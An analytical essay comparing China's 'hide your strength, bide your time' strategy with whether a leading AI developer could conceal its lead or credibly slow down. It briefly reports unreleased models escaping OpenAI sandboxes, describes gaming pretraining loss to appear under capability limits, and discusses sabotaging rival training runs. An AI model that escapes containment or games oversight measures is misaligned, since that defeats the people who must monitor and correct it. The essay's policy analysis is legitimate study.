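These cases resemble a test described in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019). When an established power withdraws from a region, a hostile rising state is freer to act and more likely to reveal what it wants, so good behaviour is more reassuring after the withdrawal than before it. China did badly on this test three times. However, a state that wanted only the reefs would have taken them at the same moments as a state that wanted to dominate Asia, so the test shows little more than that China was opportunistic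 about its claims. Yoder's doctoral dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, found that leaders seldom think of withdrawal as a test.

Paal did not think the sinister interpretation had won. He suggested that China match its conduct to its leaders' reassurances again and resume mentioning Deng's phrase favourably, after which observers might return to the generous interpretation. Shambaugh (2011), in *Coping with a Conflicted China*, also asked whether the new toughness was a passing phase.

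### Pillsbury and "prepare for revenge"

Pillsbury's 2015 book presented the most extreme version of the sinister interpretation. According to *War of words*, an article in the South China Morning Post, he claimed that the official English version of Deng's phrase, which he gave as "bide your time, build your capability", hid its real meaning, "prepare for revenge". China's ambassador in Washington, Cui Tiankai, said there were much better books.

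The translation is wrong. The idea of revenge belongs to the story of King Goujian, which has its own idiom, as Xiong Guangkai had complained years earlier. Pillsbury emphasizes that story, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Hundred-Year Marathon' outlines a long-term Chinese strategy to replace the US* recounts.

Pillsbury (2017), in the Senate testimony *American Leadership in the Asia-Pacific, Part 4*, calls the phrase an admonition from the Warring States period, when rival kingdoms fought over China until 221 BC. But the earliest source that Yang, a retired diplomat, gives for either half of the phrase is a prince who lived more than 700 years later. In the same testimony, Pillsbury translates the phrase as "hide your ambitions and build your capability", with no mention of revenge.

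Pillsbury treats other Chinese terms in the same way. In *A Secret Plot by an Ancient Civilization to Take Over the World*, Blanchette points out that Pillsbury turns *da tong*, an old Confucian term for a world at peace, into "an era of unipolar dominance". Pillsbury also defines *wu wei*, the Daoist idea of effortless action, as getting others to do your work. Blanchette found that several footnotes did not support the text, and that many claims depended on private conversations that nobody could check. In response to the charge that Chinese officers look for lessons in ancient wars, Blanchette notes that American officers study Thucydides.

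Mattis (2015), in *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception*, also disputes Pillsbury's claim that Mao drew Nixon into the opening of relations. Mattis notes that Nixon had called for bringing China into "the family of nations" in a 1967 article, two years before the first Chinese signal that Pillsbury describes. Pillsbury's book, *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, has defenders, including Waldron (2015), who calls it "by and large accurate" in his review.

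Pillsbury could be wrong about the language and still right that China's leaders meant to overtake the United States. Doshi makes a more careful case for that view with much better evidence. More seriously, Pillsbury treats friendly Chinese behaviour as part of the deception, so China cannot prove him wrong by behaving well. His view was still influential. He advised Donald Trump's transition team, and people in Washington credited the book with shaping the new administration's policy.

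### The turn to open competition

In its National Security Strategy of December 2017, the Trump administration judged earlier China policy a failure. It called China a "revisionist" power, meaning one that wants to change the international order, and accused it of seeking "to shape a world antithetical to U.S. values and interests" (quoted in McFaul, *Trump's Irrational and Ineffective Policy Toward China*).

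Some Democrats had reached a similar conclusion. Two former Obama officials, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the beliefs behind American policy looked "increasingly tenuous". The National Interest's *How America's Foreign Policy Establishment Got China Wrong* welcomed this concession as rare among senior policymakers. By the 2024 election, every faction competing to shape Trump's next China policy took a tough line as its starting point, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Battle to Shape Trump's China Policy* (2024).

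Americans often treated two disappointments with China as one. China had become more threatening abroad, which is relevant to whether its earlier restraint had been sincere. It also had not become more liberal at home, but Deng and his successors had never promised that it would, so this is poor evidence that they were hiding anything.

American politics had changed as well. In an exchange released by the privacy group EPIC (2020), a Chinese scholar replying to Campbell and Ratner wrote that Chinese specialists on the United States found the country increasingly unrecognisable. Trump later moved away from the policy he had started. On a visit to Beijing, he gave up trying to check Chinese power and relied on his personal bond with Xi, according to The Atlantic's *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't*. China had not returned to a low profile by then, so Washington's attitude depends on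 more than Chinese restraint.

### Whether restraint worked

China prospered during its years of restraint. Its share of world manufacturing rose from about 6 percent to nearly 32 percent in roughly 25 years, as Doshi told the podcast ChinaTalk, while the American share fell by half to 15 percent. Batson notes in *The reserve army of rural labor* that joining the World Trade Organization brought China huge gains in export markets. For most of this period, the United States made no serious attempt to stop China's rise.

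But Washington had other reasons to leave China alone. American companies wanted Chinese customers and cheap Chinese labour, and lobbied hard for the trade bill of 2000. Trade survived even when China dropped its restraint. About three months after the missile tests of March 1996, the House voted two to one to let China keep normal trading terms.

Terrorism also affected how Washington saw China. George W. Bush had called China a competitor during his presidential campaign, but after the September 2001 attacks he needed help elsewhere. In January 2002 he spoke of a common danger "erasing old rivalries". China had done very little to earn this change. Chinese observers later credited Trump with moving American strategy from the war on terror to competition with China, according to The Asan Forum's *China's Strategic Thinking toward the US Role in the Indo-Pacific, 2017-2020*.

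Restraint probably helped most when a decision was close. The trade bill would have failed in May 2000 if 20 members of the House had changed sides, and another missile crisis that spring might well have moved that many. The low profile gave people who favoured tolerating China's growth fewer embarrassing incidents to explain, but it was probably not the main reason Americans tolerated that growth.

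### Rereading the quiet years

Once China became more assertive, Americans reinterpreted the earlier period, which can be quite reasonable. Suppose the analyst who saw a low profile put the chance that China was biding its time at 29 percent. If 80 percent of waiting states become assertive when they grow strong, but only 25 percent of contented ones do, that estimate rises to 57 percent. If 60 percent of contented states would also become assertive, perhaps because of neighbours' rival claims or pressure from nationalists at home, it rises only to 35 percent. Much of the argument between Johnston and his critics about 2010 could be put in these terms.

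*A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* describes Xi as expanding China's influence in East Asia with the wealth and power that Deng, Jiang and Hu had built up. That doesn't show that they built it up for this purpose. China may instead have been the kind of state Mastro has in mind, which wants power first and decides later how to use it. Such a state would have looked content in 2000, and by 2015 it would have looked as though it had been waiting, without having lied at either time.

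### A slogan that rivals can read

Deng's phrase made this rereading much easier. Suppose the analyst learns that the rising state's leaders tell their officials to hide their strength and bide their time. If waiting states are twice as likely as contented ones to give such advice, the analyst's estimate that the state is waiting rises from 30 to 46 percent. Quiet conduct can no longer lower that estimate, because the analyst now expects almost all waiting states to be quiet. If 99 percent of waiting states and 95 percent of contented ones keep a low profile, seeing a low profile raises the estimate very slightly.

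Rosato makes the same point about states in general. He thinks they all follow Deng's advice to conceal their plans until they are ready, and that knowing this about each other makes them trust each other even less.

China would have had difficulty keeping the advice secret, because a government that wants thousands of officials to behave quietly has to tell them so, and some of what it tells them will get out. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that difficulty keeping secrets can help an honest state. Its friendly public stance is more reassuring when a hostile government would find it costly to hide its real plans. China's closed political system made its friendly stance less convincing, and one of the few pieces of internal guidance that did get out was an instruction to lie low.

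Yet American newspapers had reported the phrase by 1991, the Pentagon began printing it in 2002, and engagement continued for another fifteen years. The slogan seems to have done little damage while Americans had other reasons to be patient. It did more after China's conduct changed, because people who saw sinister motives in that conduct could then cite the slogan as an apparent confession. Praising the phrase again, as Paal suggested China do, would probably have made things worse, since every mention would have reminded Americans of "bide our time".

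## Whether an AI leader could hide its lead

Deng advised restraint when China was weak and he feared that stronger countries would crush it. An AI leader, meaning the state or company with the most capable AI, is already ahead. It fears instead that rivals will catch up, steal its models, unite against it or sabotage its work.

An AI leader has some of the same reasons to hide its strength. If it seems only slightly ahead, other states have less reason to form a coalition against it or restrict its access to chips. But a company with the world's best AI can hardly claim to be weak, whereas Deng's successors could truthfully say that China was poor.

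Postponing confrontation is also riskier for a leader, because it will be relatively weaker later if its rivals are catching up. The exception is a leader that expects its lead to widen because it uses its AI to speed up its own research. Such a leader is already strong and still growing stronger, so it has more to gain from secrecy and its rivals have more to fear.

### What is worth hiding

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) examines how states at peace handle secret military capabilities. A state has to reveal a weapon to impress a rival with it, but doing so lets the rival prepare for it. Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will wipe out life on earth if anyone attacks, but the device deters nobody because the Soviets haven't announced it yet.

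Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Presumably duplication matters because a state that has another way to do the same job loses less if exposure spoils the revealed capability. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a state can reveal part of a capability, for example by letting everyone know that its missiles can hit ships at a certain range while keeping the technical details secret.

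AI companies already do something similar. They sell access to their models and publish test scores, but most of the leading ones keep their training methods and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret. This fits Green and Long's reasoning. A company can replace a model within months, so it loses little by showing what the model can do. A training method loses much of its value once rivals learn it, because they can use it on their own chips.

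A state that wanted AI for cyberattacks would also have more reason to hide its model's abilities, since its targets could repair their software if they knew which flaws the model had found. But secrecy would limit testing. Holmes warns that a weapon may fail in war if its owner has never practised with it under realistic conditions, and a model that only a few people have used is likely to have undiscovered faults.

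### Stronger models behind closed doors

AI companies hold stronger models than they release. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some of the company's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released similar figures the month before. Kaplan noted that AI companies rarely share such data.

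Kaplan's figures include three models that Anthropic had not released. The scores below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves and exposes three very strong internal models". The scores use Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one number.

| 2026 | Released model | Score | Unreleased model's score | Gap |
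|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

An outsider who judged Anthropic by its products would have been nearly right in August but clearly wrong by November. Its unreleased models improved by 10.5 points between August and November, and at that pace a gap of 6.9 points is about two months of work.

OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, and Anthropic does not know how it would score on the index. On released models, Anthropic led 179.4 to 176.4, although it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Because each company had a stronger unreleased model, neither could be sure which was leading.

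Better algorithms are harder to see than new models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute", 2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point and attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms.

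A rival that knows how good a model is but overestimates the compute behind it will underestimate its maker's methods. The rival may conclude that the leader is ahead because it has more chips, which the rival can count and perhaps match, when the leader is ahead because of techniques the rival has never seen.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a company's AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that only evidence from inside the companies, not public tests of a model, can measure this. The size of the speedup may be the most important thing for a rival to know, because it affects whether the lead will grow.

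A leader could also publish accurate but misleading numbers. Both companies released their "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that makes it useful. A developer could make this number look worse without weakening the final product, for example by changing how it ends pretraining. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that this would cost almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To look weak on an index of finished abilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

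### Cooling towers, leaks and customers

AI supercomputers are much harder to hide than AI methods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 of them using public data. The largest contain over 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much an outsider can work out about a single site. Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, used commercial satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that calculated how much power the computers could use. Coloured smears on some of the cooling fans in the images indicated that the fans were turning, and so that the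 buildings were in use.

They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They arrived at computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

Rivals also get plenty of warning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) begins its timeline with land clearing in October 2023, twenty months before the first building began operating. It projects that the only new building under construction in August 2026 will open in February 2028. A state building an enormous AI centre in secret would have to hide years of construction, thousands of deliveries and a large new power supply.

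But these estimates are rough. The 81,000 figure has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. Satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute unless the companies that rent it out have to identify their customers.

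Anthropic's disclosure makes this problem worse. If Horinger's chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A site a tenth the size would take about a year and draw some 17 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, but not necessarily the strongest.

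A single training run is also only part of the work. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and later training. A small hidden site could probably copy last year's methods but would be less likely to discover new ones. A rival that watches the big sites can therefore still tell who is able to lead, though not who is actually ahead.

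People are another source of information. In the spring of 2026, a leak revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model, Mythos, which the company believed to be a large advance in hacking ability. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #162* that the source code of Claude Code, one of the company's main products, leaked in the same week. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

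Foreign intelligence services may be able to discover an AI company's lead without a leak. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think a state needs only one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging service many offices use, to spy on most AI companies. If they are right, a company may be able to hide its lead from the public and from commercial competitors but not from a hostile government.

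Companies also have to sell their models, because data centres cost billions to build. Customers and investors want to see what they are paying for. A company that kept its best model secret for years would lose business to competitors with weaker models, although it could hold it back for a few months and use it for research. A state with its own AI project would not have this problem, but it would still need chips, electricity and people.

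A leader therefore probably couldn't hide that it is among the leaders. It could more easily hide how far ahead it is, at least for a few months.

### Sabotage on suspicion

A rival that can see huge data centres but not the models inside has to guess how capable they are. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that it would not wait to find out. If a state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, it might lose control of the AI and endanger everybody. If it kept control, it might be able to dominate every other state. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case.

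"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side knows that attacking would bring its own ruin. Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance should expect its rivals to wreck the project, and that expectation should deter it from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious responses. A rival would start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, perhaps by blackmailing an employee into corrupting the training data. It could then launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Covert sabotage works well against AI projects because training is unpredictable even without interference, so a company whose new model disappoints may not know whether it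 was sabotaged or unlucky.

Moving underground probably would not protect an AI leader. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and the project would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers or disloyal employees could still reach it afterwards.

This scheme is less reliable if a leader can hide its lead, because the threat of sabotage deters a leader only if it expects rivals to notice the project in time. If it thinks it can finish in secret, it may try. Its rivals know this, so they have reason to act on weaker evidence. In the earlier example of a secret weapons programme, a suspicion of 20 percent was enough for war. Sabotage risks far less than war, so a much smaller suspicion might be enough to prompt it. An innocent company could lose a training run or a data centre because a foreign government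 had misread its silence.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that rumours alone could cause alarm. They want rivals to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spying. One day an AI system might inspect a site and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing company secrets.

Even with inspections, a leader might find it hard to prove that it had nothing to hide. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable tasks as well as people can. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so an inspector would need access to a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

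### Critics of the sabotage threat

Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat behind MAIM is not credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He sees no obvious point at which a rival's progress would justify an attack, and doubts that intelligence would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Each government would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, ready to strike on a misunderstanding.

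The point about hundreds of targets is a stronger argument against bombing than against covert sabotage, since a government may only need to spoil one important training run. But it has to know which run that is, and Mazarr's doubts about intelligence apply fully here. Anthropic's figures on compute support those doubts, because they suggest that an important run could happen at many more sites than outsiders had assumed.

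Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He may be right about the steps, but small steps can come quickly. Outsiders did not react to Anthropic's unreleased models because they did not know about them, and a rival that learns of ten small steps at once may react as it would to one large step.

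Fearon, who set out the commitment problem, argues in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe that even a large lead in AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off computer networks, and the attacker could never test its whole plan in advance. If he is right, China and the United States have less to fear from each other's secret models than MAIM assumes.

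Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that a government could attack because of even a mistaken belief that its nuclear weapons were about to become useless. Sarah Kreps likewise considers the long period of uncertainty before AGI more dangerous than its arrival, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees about speed, because competition already leads companies to neglect safety. But Kreps's argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed, and a fast race between secretive competitors would have both the uncertainty she describes and the neglect of safety Brundage describes.

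RAND's *Infinite Potential* offers a little evidence of how officials might react. It describes an exercise in which participants considered what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such a lead would last. Their own judgments about this affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. People in an exercise risk nothing, so real leaders might be more careful, but they would also have to judge whether the lead would last and might have no better information.

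### Being ready for a surprise

A state would have less reason to attack on suspicion if it could survive being wrong. This is the idea behind the strategy proposed in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI may give its adversaries. The aim is to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out and to keep the country's options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

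Resilience has an advantage over MAIM when leads are hidden. MAIM relies on sabotage, which requires accurate knowledge of what a rival is doing, whereas stronger networks, spare power supplies and dispersed data centres are useful even if the rival's secret model is much better than expected or doesn't exist. In terms of the bargaining theory, resilience reduces the expected shift in power, which gives the two sides less reason to fight.

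The weakness of resilience is that defenders have to guess what to defend against. They can repair software now to prepare for AI-assisted hacking, but they can't prepare in detail for a weapon that only the leader's AI has devised. If the hidden lead is large and growing fast, resilience may give others more time without closing the gap.

Mazarr proposes a similar approach, with formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, continued investment and a much more resilient society. He would also hide and disperse AI facilities so that no enemy could destroy them all. But he wants the United States to offer transparency too, and a rival may not be able to tell whether a data centre is hidden to protect it or to conceal a bid for dominance.

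An AI leader might be able to do both, as the superpowers did with nuclear missile submarines. During the Cold War, each knew roughly how many the other had but not where they were, so neither could count on destroying them, and neither had to imagine a secret fleet. An AI leader could similarly let rivals know how capable its best models were while keeping the location of its backup sites secret. This is close to Holmes's advice to reveal a capability and conceal its details. But submarines are much easier to count than abilities, and a submarine fleet, unlike an AI leader's models, does not become noticeably stronger every month.

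### Months instead of decades

Deng's approach would be hard to copy mainly because AI advances so quickly. China caught up over decades. In AI, the record for the computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In one autumn, the lead of Anthropic's unreleased models over its products grew from 1.2 points to 6.9.

Fast AI progress makes a lead easier to hide, because a company that could never keep a secret for ten years may keep one for three months. But three months of secrecy would give an AI leader little of what China gained from two decades of mostly open growth. The leader would have to turn its lead into a lasting advantage before a leak, a spy or a competitor's next model ended that lead.

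The leader's rivals would also have less time. Washington could wait and watch China, but an official who suspects that a rival's AI has begun to improve itself may believe that in a year it will be too late to act. Even a false suspicion would then be dangerous, because the leader might have only weeks to disprove it.

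## Whether an AI leader could hold back openly and be believed

A company that leads in AI can avoid alarming rivals by slowing down and saying so publicly, instead of hiding its lead. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in small ways in the autumn of 2026, and their announcements are the best evidence so far of how others react when an AI leader promises restraint.

### Restrained conduct and restrained growth

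Deng wanted China to behave quietly while its economy grew as fast as possible. A pause in AI development is almost the opposite, because it limits growth but not conduct. During a pause, a company can still lobby against its competitors and advertise that it has the best model in the world.

The difference matters because of the commitment problem. A rival fears how strong the rising state will be later, and politeness today does not change that. In the worked example of two states dividing a prize, politeness was not a factor, and one way for the rising state to avoid an attack was to give up some of its future strength.

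Restrained growth addresses this fear only while the restraint lasts. A pause with an end date delays the leader's future strength without limiting it, so it helps a rival mainly by giving it time to catch up. If a company is six months ahead and stops all work for six weeks, its lead shrinks to about four and a half months. If it stops only one kind of work, its lead may hardly shrink.

AI companies also have a reason to slow down that Deng did not. The people who run them say they might lose control of their own models, whereas Deng never thought China's growth was dangerous to China. This selfish motive should make the companies' restraint easier to believe, since it does not depend on goodwill towards a rival. It also means a company will speed up again as soon as it thinks its models are safe.

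### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced

Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the AI companies. In July 2026 employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, and says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

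Amodei (2026) followed this on 30 November with commitments in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. On the same day, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become. OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

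| Announced restraint | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check | How quickly the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | A later model; over 100 technical staff moved to other work | Little, without access to its computers or staff | At once, by starting the run |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly slower research after each new model | Little, without people inside the company | At once; Anthropic calls it an experiment |
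| Anthropic's pause in general release | Lost sales | Anyone can see which models are on sale | Within days |
| OpenAI's September pause | Eleven days of training and testing | Little | Already over |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nothing until other companies agree | Depends on the measure; OpenAI names no inspector | Nothing to reverse yet |

Amodei called the pretraining delay "substantial", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By his estimate, American AI companies usually stay within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The six-week delay is between 12 and 23 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the staff Anthropic moved came from the teams that push its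 models forward.

However, Anthropic did not stop its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks announced, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A company determined to dominate the industry could easily accept a three-day delay, so rivals can infer very little from it about what Anthropic wants. Investors do not seem to have expected it to cost the company much either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though they may have risen for other reasons.

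Anthropic has made itself easier to check than most companies. It has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. A few weeks before the delay, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from AI's help. The finding was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, which is some evidence that METR could report freely. It also makes a delay of a few days look even smaller.

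The 14-day wait is better aimed, because rivals have most reason to fear a leader that uses each model to build the next one faster. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using a model from the same group, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to every new model, but it is still small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

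Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that 60 days would delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new commitments, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that he should have given the slower speed as 85 km/h.

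The wait also leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as capabilities research. It can use a new model for safety research from the first day, and some of what it learns may also make later models more capable.

Pausing general release is closer to Deng's approach because it limits how the company uses its strength, not how fast that strength grows. A pause loses the company sales and anyone can observe it, so in those respects it is Anthropic's most convincing commitment. But Anthropic can keep using the unreleased models itself, which widens the gap between what it has and what outsiders can see. A foreign government worried about a concealed lead can't easily tell whether a company is withholding its best models to protect the public or to get further ahead.

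OpenAI's pauses both followed accidents. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where a company trains and tests a model. An AI agent escaped another sandbox before the September pause, which OpenAI says came "at a real competitive cost". It probably did, but even an ambitious company has good reason to stop and repair its containment when it has just failed. Amodei said that no particular incident had led to Anthropic's delay, which makes it better evidence that a company is willing to hold back, even if it was less of a competitive setback.

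According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That should make future pauses safer and easier to start, though OpenAI can presumably restart a job quickly too.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, another form of the pretraining loss, which a developer can make look worse with almost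 no downside. A company that wanted to appear to be under the limit would have a strong incentive to do this. Still, OpenAI's proposal is the only one of these measures that deals with how capable AI may eventually become, and not just how soon.

### How Chinese officials and media responded

The Chinese government and state media gave their main response in September, before Anthropic had delayed anything, so they were reacting to Amodei's first essay. In it he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, but also said that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

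Global Times, a state-run newspaper, replied that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, was milder, saying that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

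Chinese experts went further in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times article. They argued that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate were trying to contain China because they were anxious that it was catching up. They could cite Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who had just said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and President Trump, who had said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

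A Global Times editorial is weak evidence of what China's leaders think, since the newspaper would probably attack any argument for chip controls. Other evidence suggests they take some of AI's risks seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. When Xi visited Washington that September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments were able to cooperate on something small despite distrust of Amodei's larger plan.

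China also has a reason to distrust an equal slowdown, even if everyone keeps to it. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on some test, its rival's scores 88, and each gains 2 points a month. The rival will reach the leader's present level in six months. If both countries halve their pace, that will take twelve months, so the leader will have twice as long to use abilities that its rival lacks. But the rival will also have more time to prepare for whatever the leader builds next.

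A ceiling would let the rival catch up. If both countries agreed to stop at 110, the leader would get there in five months and the rival in eleven. China should therefore find OpenAI's idea of agreed limits more attractive than a common speed limit, provided the limits do not loosen every time the leader reaches one. Chip controls make either arrangement worse for China. If they halved its pace but not the leader's, China would need 22 months to reach the ceiling.

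Amodei says openly that he wants the United States to stay ahead. He thinks pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping the export controls. These policies are consistent, since the controls help preserve the lead that gives American companies room to slow down. But a Chinese official could equally well conclude that the United States is using safety as an excuse to keep its lead.

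Amodei has to persuade Americans who fear losing to China, so he tells them that the United States will keep its lead. That argument reassures them but worries China. China's diplomats had a similar problem if they used *taoguang yanghui* to persuade hardliners to be cautious by suggesting that China's time would come.

Lifland would like the United States to go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. A full pause would be a much bigger sacrifice than Anthropic's delay, so it would be a much better signal. But under his plan, which Chinese officials can also read, the United States would resume development if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

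Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, and says little about China when he describes those choices. Lifland thinks safety would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not hold back long enough on its own. If Lifland is right, there is no safe way to build superintelligence unless China and the United States can believe each other's promises.

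### How Americans read China's AI policy

Americans have much the same difficulty with China. The Chinese government strongly emphasizes getting AI into ordinary factories, offices and public services. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can run them, and Xi presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. This could be a sincere preference, a way of coping with a shortage of chips, or a new version of hiding and biding.

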